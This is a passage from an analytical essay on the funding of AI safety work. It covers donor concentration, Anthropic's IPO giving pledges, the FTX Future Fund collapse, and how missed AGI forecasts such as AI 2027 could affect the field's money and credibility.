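In 2025 Coefficient Giving provided 72% of the $566 million, Longview 11%, the SFF 6% and Macroscopic 5%. The squares of all eight funders' shares add up to 0.54, which means the funding was more concentrated than if two funders had each given half. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when this sum exceeds 0.18.

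The expected figures for 2026 give 0.33, equivalent to about three equal funders. Much of this improvement depends on $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a charity that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Without that money, the result would be 0.42, the same as in the invented example.

Funders with different names can also share a donor. Moskovitz is providing $29 million of the SFF's main round in 2026 and about $5 million of Lightcone's first round. Adding both sums to Coefficient Giving's share raises the 2026 result only from 0.33 to 0.35. More seriously, the calculation treats donors as independent, although several hold similar beliefs about AI and their fortunes may rise and fall together.

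### Belief in short timelines

In its September post, Coefficient Giving explains why it is growing so quickly. The head of its AI and biosecurity grants writes that many experts now think transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, could arrive within a few years. The author's own timelines have also shortened because of rapid technical progress, AI companies' revenue and experience using the systems. But the post describes most of the work as "worth doing even under long timelines".

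Alexander Berger, the chief executive, had been harder to persuade. In the March letter, he admits that for several years he half expected progress to slow down, and that people with short timelines had made better predictions than he had. In a footnote, he concedes that extrapolating from recent progress can also drive bubbles. He quotes Licklider, the first head of ARPA's computing office, who said in 1965 that people overestimate what can happen in a year and underestimate what can happen in five or ten.

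Berger warned in the same letter that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, but six months later it was on course to nearly triple. Coefficient Giving had also simplified its approvals, so that a typical grant needed the active agreement of only one person besides the main investigator. It approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation, about as fast as ARPA moved in the 1960s.

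Several reasons for giving more, or giving sooner, do not require short timelines. One, given in the March letter, is that better AI models had made safety experiments easier, so money and talent were now scarcer than good research ideas. Another, from the September post, is that organisations need time to hire and plan before an expected wave of new donations. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, paid Apart Research $200,000 for tests of manipulation by AI because the European Union's AI Office needed them before gaining enforcement powers in August.

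| Reason for large or fast grants | Does it hold if transformative AI is decades away? |
|---|---|
| Transformative AI may arrive within a few years | No |
| Current models make useful experiments possible | Yes |
| Organisations must grow before new donors arrive | Yes, if the donors do arrive |
| Regulators need tests by a fixed date | Yes |

Most of the projects could therefore still seem worthwhile if donors changed their minds about timelines, but donors might cut their budgets. Imagine a donor with $10 billion who wants to spend it before transformative AI arrives. The donor should spend $2 billion a year if that is five years away, but $400 million a year would be enough if it is 25 years away. The donor could think every project worthwhile in both cases and still cut annual spending by 80%.

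However, donors may not need to think short timelines are likely. One commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a sceptical forum post from late 2025, argued that a 10% chance of transformative AI within the decade was enough to justify the spending. Others replied that the money could go to dangers such as nuclear war, and that some AI safety campaigns might do harm. Those objections are fair, but they concern whether the money is well spent, not whether donors need to be confident in the forecast.

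### Political attention

Public institutes depend most directly on politics. In 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both dropped the word "safety" but continued to test AI systems, much as Britain's Alvey programme paid for AI in the 1980s under another name. Researchers whose work fits the new names may lose little, but governments can also change the institutes' purpose.

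Politicians cannot cut charitable funding so easily, but they can make giving uncomfortable. Many of the field's donors belong to or sympathise with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it will do the most good. Bradley Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that the Trump White House has sharply criticised the movement and drawn attention to its interest in animal welfare and in comparing the value of different lives. A former White House official circulated a 2010 blog post in which Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compared the death of an adult with that of an infant.

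Some donors have become more careful about controversy. The SFF's organisers say they do not want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. They asked a panel of nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. Manifund reports that the Long-Term Future Fund, which had given $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024, closed in August 2026, partly because of institutional friction over grants close to policy. This caution was probably less of a threat to research on how models work than to campaigning.

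Attention can also bring in money. The European deadline that hurried Founders Pledge's grants existed because politicians had written AI rules into law. The demand this law creates does not depend on anyone's predictions of when advanced AI will arrive, though it would shrink if Europe weakened or delayed the law.

### The value of AI companies' shares

The largest possible source of new donations is stock in the companies whose products safety researchers worry about. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, it repeated its seven founders' promise to give away 80% of their equity. According to the filing, the pledges are voluntary and revocable, and their recipients and timing are undecided (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

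Anthropic's founders hold about 1.69 billion shares. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) values their charitable pledge at $112 billion at the offer price. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that trading opened 34% above that price on 19 November.

| Price used | Per share | Value of the pledge |
|---|---|---|
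| Last private sale | About $59 | $79 billion |
| Offer price | $83 | $112 billion |
| Start of trading | $111.50 | About $151 billion |

The pledged sum nearly doubled in less than four weeks and could fall just as quickly. Even so, 1% of the pledge at the offer price would be $1.1 billion, slightly more than Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports that many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, which favours global health as well as AI safety. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a separate Public Benefit Fund, and has suggested the fund could help workers affected by AI. Many of the company's 5,300 employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027.

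*We're building grantmaking.ai*, the announcement of a new database for donors, predicts billions in new AI safety funding from sources that include AI companies' employees. Coefficient Giving cites the same expected funding as a reason to help organisations expand now. If the money does not arrive, some of those organisations will have hired people for work that nobody wants to fund.

Some existing donors also have links to AI shares. Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic, though a spokesperson said they moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion in October 2026. Astralis, by contrast, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

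In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The concern is that AI companies, their suppliers and their lenders depend on one another, so trouble at one could spread to the rest. The Bank also thought share prices looked high on some measures and depended on AI companies earning the profits investors expected.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. But he puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, give a figure of $417 billion, which covers only future leases of computing and infrastructure. If revenue stopped growing, Anthropic would find such commitments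 much harder to meet, and its shares would probably fall long before it ran out of money.

### Whether a crash would dry up the funding

*How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* predicted that AI share prices would collapse but that funding for effective altruism would not dry up. Its judgment of the technology has aged badly. It said generative AI had little practical or financial value for businesses, but Anthropic alone then took in $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026. Its prediction about funding deserves to be taken more seriously.

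Most of the current money comes from donors who were giving before the boom. The July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, were long established in the field, and that AI's prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly interested donors. Coefficient Giving says that a shortage of staff limits it more than anything else. A funder in that position could lose some of its assets without immediately making fewer grants.

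A rough calculation partly supports the prediction. If a crash ended the OpenAI Foundation's grants and halved everyone else's, the $1,852 million expected for 2026 would fall to $801 million, still 41% more than donors gave in 2025. But it would be 57% less than organisations had been told to expect, a deeper cut than DARPA's AI and robotics researchers suffered in the late 1980s. The field would survive, but many of its recent hires would lose their jobs.

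The halving is an assumption, and a donor with large reserves could spend more in a crash. Donors have had to respond before when one fortune disappeared and others shrank.

### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, who had become a billionaire through his cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022. It paid for work meant to protect humanity's long-term future, including AI safety and pandemic prevention. The fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million. That was almost as much as Open Philanthropy committed to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding two years later, although the Future Fund's total also covered other causes.

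In November customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not pay them. The fund's entire staff resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. It is unclear how much of the $160 million had reached the recipients by then, and the fund never gave the hundreds of millions more that it had talked of giving later. Bankman-Fried eventually received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

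Researchers and small organisations that had hired staff or left other jobs because they had been promised a grant suddenly had no income. Those who had already received their money could still lose it, because the administrators of a bankrupt company can try to recover payments for its creditors. Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity for several effective altruist organisations, agreed to return about $27 million.

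Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost grants, and the SFF offered them a faster route to funding, but together they filled only part of the gap. Technology shares had fallen sharply during 2022, which had already reduced what Moskovitz and Tuna could give. Open Philanthropy, the largest donor, kept giving, but it paused most new commitments to work on the long-term future and then raised its standard for approving them, just as more people needed its help. This is the best evidence on what a crash would do.

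The grantees lost their money because of fraud at FTX, a company that had nothing to do with their research, and not because a forecast about AI had failed. AI was advancing quickly, and ChatGPT appeared less than three weeks after the bankruptcy. FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic, and its administrators sold that stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to help repay creditors.

AI safety recovered much faster than British AI did after Lighthill. By 2025 donors were giving the field more than three times what the Future Fund had committed to all its causes. One likely reason is that the remaining donors still believed in the work, whereas British researchers had lost their sponsor's confidence as well as its money.

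AI safety got 72% of its funding from Coefficient Giving in 2025. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. That may be true in animal welfare, but AI safety's reliance on Coefficient Giving suggests it isn't true there. When the Future Fund failed, a larger donor could step in. The other funders on Manifund's list gave $157 million between them in 2025, and they would have had to more than triple their giving to replace Coefficient Giving if it had stopped that year.

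## What a missed forecast would do to AI safety's funding and credibility

Some of the best-known people in AI safety have attached dates to their warnings, and the most prominent dates fall between late 2026 and the end of 2027. If those dates pass without the predicted AI, donors and politicians may hold the forecasts against the field, as Lighthill did in 1972.

### The dated forecasts

Most of the forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual work at least as well as people can. The most widely read is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, an AI company automates its programming and then its research during 2027, and by the end of the year its systems far surpass people.

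The team was less confident than its title suggested. In the launch announcement, *Introducing AI 2027*, it asked whether things would really move this fast and answered, "Sort of no". Kokotajlo thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but his median, the date by which he gave even odds, had already moved to 2028. The most likely year and the median often differ. For example, if someone gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and the rest later, their most likely year is 2027 but their median is the end of 2029.

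The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median AGI forecasts of Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland over several years. The last row below applies the roughly 18-month shift the group reported in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | unknown |
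| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Newspapers reported the January 2026 figures as a delay to the apocalypse. The Irish Examiner's headline, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, was typical. The AI Futures Project complained that such reports exaggerated the change by comparing its old most likely year with its new median. Kokotajlo's median had slipped by about two and a half years since the scenario came out.

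The forecast dates moved much closer in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027, meaning AI that a company would rather have without any human researchers than have the best human researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

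Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", but he didn't give a probability. He also argued that companies could not keep multiplying their spending on computing power much beyond 2030, so AGI might take far longer if it did not come this decade. He then started an investment fund, also called Situational Awareness, to bet on his view of AI.

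Anthropic made the firmest statement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October 2024 that what he called powerful AI could come "as early as 2026" but might take much longer. The following March the company told the White House's science office that it expected such systems "in late 2026 or early 2027". It said they would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make the prediction precise enough to test and gave that version about a 6% chance. The estimate dates from late 2025, before the rapid progress of the following year.

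Forecasters outside this circle expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports forecasts of when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave a median date of 2047 and a median chance of 80% that it would happen at all. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance implied by a median date gives roughly a 40% chance by 2047. The November forecast from Lifland and his colleagues is about twenty years earlier, even though it sets a harder target, requiring AI to be better than top experts at virtually all tasks.

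### Where progress stands

It is too early to say that the 2027 forecasts have failed, and recent evidence has mostly moved in their favour. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that the figure doubles about every 3.6 months.

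A computer can check the answers to those tasks. Models do worse when the work needs judgment. METR also asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff did not find one of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The November forecasts rest mainly on a different study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was advancing AI about twice as fast as in earlier years, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused most of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the original *AI 2027* scenario. Even under their fastest model, such a result had less than a 4% chance, so their last big error was underestimating the speed-up.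 But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check METR's estimate.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, first endorsed METR's findings and then grew less comfortable with them. His main point is that METR studied AI's ability to speed up AI research but had no evidence on the next step, from AI that is brilliant at AI research to AI that outdoes experts in every subject. That step is the one people with long timelines mostly doubt, because it may require data from the outside world that no amount of research can replace.

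Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend in METR's tests with records of how AI performs on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, he projects a time horizon of 26.7 hours from the trend, but estimates about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google from the companies' records. However, some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone, and neither company's records cover Anthropic.

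AI appears to be improving very fast, but forecasting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is still a gamble. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026), who is hardly a sceptic, puts the probability at somewhat under 50%. The forecast is therefore quite likely to miss even if everyone has reasoned well.

### How much trust a miss would cost

Suppose an audience is evenly split between two views of a group of forecasters. Half of it believes that the group's probabilities are sound, and the other half believes that the true chance of the event was only 5%. The group says that AGI has a probability *p* of arriving by the end of 2027, and it does not arrive. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the new level of trust:

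trust after a miss = 0.5(1 − *p*) / [0.5(1 − *p*) + 0.5 × 0.95] = (1 − *p*) / (1.95 − *p*)

With *p* at 50%, the result is 0.5 / 1.45, or about 34%. With *p* at 90%, it is 0.1 / 1.05, or about 10%.

| Stated probability | Trust if AGI does not arrive | Trust if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49% | 67% |
| 35% | 41% | 88% |
| 50% | 34% | 91% |
| 65% | 27% | 93% |
| 90% | 10% | 95% |

The table shows both ends of the range that Lifland and his colleagues gave. On these assumptions, an uneventful 2027 would reduce their credibility by between a fifth and almost half, which is unpleasant but survivable. One miss on a 50% forecast is weak evidence against a forecaster, since even a perfectly calibrated one misses half of such forecasts.

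The calculation also helps explain why forecasters aren't put off. Someone who sincerely believes the 50% figure expects trust to rise to 91% half the time and fall to 34% the other half. That averages 63%, so stating the forecast looks like a good bet to them.

Two things could make the real loss much worse. First, audiences may not remember the probability. A politician who heard "2027" as a near certainty will lose as much trust in the group as if it had said 90%, even if the footnotes gave a lower figure. The newspaper coverage of January 2026 suggests that many people did hear it that way. Second, several forecasts may fail. Three separate 50% forecasts that all fail would lower trust from 50% to about 13%. Forecasts of the same event with a changing date are not really separate, but a tired audience may count them as if they were.

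Audiences will also have seen how much AI has improved. If AI in December 2027 can do most of a programmer's job and is still improving every month, missing the date for AGI may seem minor. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. A forecast that gets the direction right but is off by a year or two should do less damage than one that gets both the direction and the date wrong.

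### Why safety may share the old exposure

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works on AI policy, has warned that aggressive timelines are setting safety advocates up for a "boy who cried wolf" moment. In her view, once 2027 passes, people will remember who was wrong and stop listening. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* makes a similar prediction about effective altruism's credibility after an AI crash.

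A loss of credibility is most worrying if AI progress slows. If advanced AI turns out to be twenty years away, there is time to write good laws, train researchers and negotiate treaties, all of which take years of political support. Advocates who had promised an emergency would have the least influence in this scenario, although their credibility could do the most good here because there would be more time to use it.

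Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a harsher criticism, about motives, in *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019). She argued that short timelines benefit the people who state them by bringing money and attention to anyone who claims to know what to do about AI. Such forecasts can therefore spread without good evidence, especially since doubters gain little by speaking up. Her argument does not require anyone to be lying, and it fits Feigenbaum's campaign over Japan well, since that campaign helped bring money to his own field.

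Others aim the same charge at the AI companies. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really telling investors that their work is supremely important. Parekh's *The 'AI Fear Arbitrage', and Who Profits from the Panic* (2026) discusses an essay by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who thinks the companies profit from panics about AI. It recounts how a rumour spread at the end of November 2026 that unreleased Anthropic research had broken RSA, the encryption that protects much of online banking. People told each other to fill water jugs and print their documents. Anthropic's shares rose that day, and by that night it was clear that RSA had not been broken.

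Safety researchers did not start the rumour. But the public may not distinguish a nonprofit's forecast from a company's publicity or a social media panic, so the field could lose trust over alarms it did not raise. In Lighthill's time, too, the most inflated claims embarrassed researchers who had not made them.

Taylor's argument is a good reason to check short timelines carefully, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong, because a forecast can be both profitable and true. Seven years later, several people who had short timelines in 2020 look better informed than those who did not. Some forecasters have also acted in ways her argument would not predict. Kokotajlo publicly moved his median later three times in 2025, when leaving it alone would have been more profitable, and a safety organisation gave Anthropic's prediction a 6% chance. Still, the forecasters belong to a small social circle.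 Lifland says that spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines was probably one reason his median fell in 2024.

### The replies

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, does not think the case for safety research depends on AGI being close. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he argues that if astronomers saw a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would say it was too soon to worry. When to start work depends on how long a solution will take as well as when the threat will arrive, and nobody knows how long it will take to make advanced AI safe.

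Russell's reply seems logically right, but it is less convincing as a description of fundraising. An asteroid fifty years away would justify a steady programme, but not the approval of a $10 million grant in 12 days. His reply gives donors a reason to keep funding the field, but budgets could still shrink, since they have grown partly because donors think time is short.

Another reply is that a warning differs from a promise of success. The sponsors of machine translation had paid for usable translations and did not get them. A donor to AI safety has not paid for AGI, and would presumably be pleased if it came late. The quality of the research does not depend on when AGI arrives. A warning can also prevent what it warns of. The forecasts of November 2026 apply only if nobody slows AI down, and the forecasters are calling for a pause. A quiet 2027 after an agreed pause would not refute the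 forecasts.

The condition that the companies do not slow down is sensible, but it makes the forecast harder to score unless someone says in advance how much slowing would count. If the companies slow down a little and AGI does not arrive, the forecasters will say that the condition failed, critics will say that the forecasters had an excuse ready, and both could be sincere.

The reply that deserves most weight is that forecasting too late also has a cost. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes how quickly her own predictions dated. In January 2026 the best model that METR had measured had a time horizon of about five hours, and she expected 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks a new model reached about 12, and by March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative. Readers who relied on them to plan would have been caught short.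 (Her second thoughts may have gone too far. METR's figure of 27 hours in November is close to her original 24, although METR had changed the tasks, so the two are not strictly comparable.)

If the disaster is bad enough, many false alarms are worth putting up with. When a wolf attack does 100 times as much harm as a needless trip up the hill, the villagers should accept up to 99 needless trips for every attack they prevent. But this is only true if the villagers keep coming. If each false alarm makes them less likely to respond to the next alarm, the boy has to count that harm too, and for AI it could be far larger than the harm of a needless trip. So the number of false alarms worth accepting depends on how much they really reduce people's response, which is an empirical question.

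### What false alarms do to people's response

The best evidence comes from tornado warnings. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. They found that tornadoes hurt more people in parts of the country with a higher false-alarm ratio (the share of warnings that no tornado follows), after allowing for differences such as a storm's strength. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio, a fairly ordinary difference between places, went with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries.

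They also found that false alarms and short notice did about equal harm, so forecasters could not save lives just by issuing more warnings or fewer. This is a problem for the view that AI safety should simply err on the side of alarm.

A study of hurricane evacuations had a more hopeful result. In *Crying Wolf*, Dow and Cutter (1998) studied people in South Carolina after officials ordered evacuations for two hurricanes in 1996 that both came ashore in North Carolina instead. The earlier false alarm had little effect on whether people left the second time. Residents used several sources to decide for themselves, and they did not blame officials much when a storm changed course.

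This difference may exist because people can watch a hurricane approach on television for days and see that the danger was real even though it missed them. A tornado that never forms leaves nothing to see. If so, a missed AI forecast would do less damage if AI were visibly powerful than if progress had stalled.

Tornado warnings are an imperfect comparison for AGI forecasts. Americans receive many tornado warnings and learn within an hour whether each one was right. The public will hear only a handful of AGI forecasts, each of which takes years to resolve and may end in a dispute over whether AGI has been achieved. AI safety organizations also depend on donations, unlike the weather service.

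Many people, including Semafor's Reed Albergotti, argue that fear of extinction makes people miss other dangers. In *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, Albergotti (2026) gives economic and social upheaval as examples. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this argument in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* by showing different AI headlines to more than 10,000 people. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias or misinformation. This answers Albergotti's objection fairly well, but it doesn't show what the same readers would think after the date in a headline had passed.

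### A rehearsal in August 2025

The closest precedent for a missed forecast is the reaction to GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promoted the model heavily, but many users thought it only modestly better than what they already had. Two days after the release, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", because no company's model was improving itself and leaving the others behind. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was now effectively disproved.

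No safety group had predicted AGI for August 2025, and *AI 2027* forecast it for two years later. METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at a little over two hours, which was in line with the existing trend or slightly better. People were disappointed because their experience of GPT-5 did not match the publicity, and officials who already disliked the safety movement used that disappointment against a forecast whose date had not yet arrived. Sceptical sponsors had used AI researchers' failed promises in much the same way.

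Some forecasters also became more cautious. Kokotajlo's median moved to the end of 2029 that month. But by February 2026 the best measured time horizon was roughly five times GPT-5's, and by the autumn people in Washington and elsewhere were arguing about how close AI had come to automating its own research. Charitable funding for AI safety kept growing.

The episode is good evidence that a small group of committed donors can tolerate a short disappointment, but almost no evidence about a long one. That isn't enough to conclude that the field can easily withstand a missed date. The bad publicity lasted only a few months before new models made it look foolish, and the main donors had followed the subject for years. If progress really had stopped in August 2025, no new models would have corrected the impression.

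### When a cut would be justified

If AGI does not arrive in 2027, AI safety probably should lose some of its funding. A missed forecast is evidence about AI as well as about the people who made it, and a donor who learns that there is more time has good reason to spend more slowly.

Suppose a donor thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, a 30% chance of arriving between 2028 and 2040, and a 20% chance of arriving later or never. If 2027 passes without AGI, the other two probabilities rise proportionally, to 60% and 40%, so the chance of AGI by 2040 falls from 80% to 60%. That drop might justify spreading the same fund over more years or giving somewhat less, but it could not justify abandoning the field, since the donor still thinks AGI is more likely than not by 2040.

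A donor who loses trust, by contrast, also stops believing the 30%, because it came from the same people, and may begin to doubt their judgement about which research is good. The two reactions will be hard to tell apart, perhaps even for the donor, but where the cuts fall would be a clue. A donor who now expects longer timelines would first drop projects that only made sense if time was short, such as a rushed test of a model that will soon be obsolete. Funding for training programmes and basic research should hold steady or even grow. If the donor cuts those too, and gives the money to other causes instead of saving it for later years, lost trust is the more likely explanation.

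Lighthill's advice looks more like lost trust, because he went from doubting the forecasts to dismissing the basic research.

### Remedies

The most common advice is to state probabilities and ranges instead of a single year. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) provides some experimental support for this. Participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. Those who had received more false alarms followed the salting advice less. Slightly reducing the false alarms helped little, but telling people the probability of frost improved both their trust in the advice and their decisions.

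However, the people in that experiment saw the number every time. The AI Futures Project published careful probabilities, but the public remembered the title, which named a year. A range in an appendix does little to correct that, so the uncertainty has to be in the part that people repeat. A range can also be too wide to be useful. Minsky joked that success might take "four to 400 years", a forecast that could never have embarrassed him but was too vague for any sponsor to use.

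Forecasters can also say in advance what would count as failure. Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, proposed "a collective stop loss order", named after an investor's instruction to sell if a price falls too far. If the situation in 2028 felt much as it had in June 2025, people should stop and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. He feared that people would otherwise go on forever saying that AGI was about to arrive. His condition is vague, as he admitted, and it will probably not be met, given how much AI has changed since then. But the idea is good, and a more precise version would name a test and a date. The Redwood Research post similarly asked Anthropic for intermediate predictions that people could check before the final one came due.

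Grading old forecasts in public takes little effort but is still rare. Simon, for example, was still defending his ten-year predictions after forty years. Kokotajlo and Lifland have graded theirs publicly and explained their revisions in both directions. They got bad headlines for it, which is probably why few others do it. Over several years, though, public grading should help with the audiences that matter most, such as grant-makers and officials, who can tell a forecaster who corrects mistakes from one who hides them.

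Advocates could instead avoid dates and argue from what AI can already do. A law or company policy might require a specific safeguard once a model passes a specific test, whether that happens in 2027 or 2045. People could support such a rule without agreeing on timelines. But this approach depends on outsiders seeing the test results, and Anthropic's redactions are a bad sign. Naam reasonably asks AI companies to regularly publish figures on how their systems perform on real work, as OpenAI has started to do.

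Donors can protect themselves by choosing work that is useful whether AGI arrives soon or not. Mowshowitz warns against plans that need more time than 2027 allows, and against plans with no fallback if 2027 passes without AGI. Hedging has a cost, because a ten-year training programme is worth little if AGI arrives next autumn, and an emergency project may be worth little if it does not. Coefficient Giving's claim that most of its grants would be worth making even under long timelines suggests that this trade-off is smaller than it sounds. The claim would be more convincing if the organisation published which individual grants it would not make, and how large its budget would be, if AGI were twenty years away. Grantees could then plan ahead for a 2027 without AGI.
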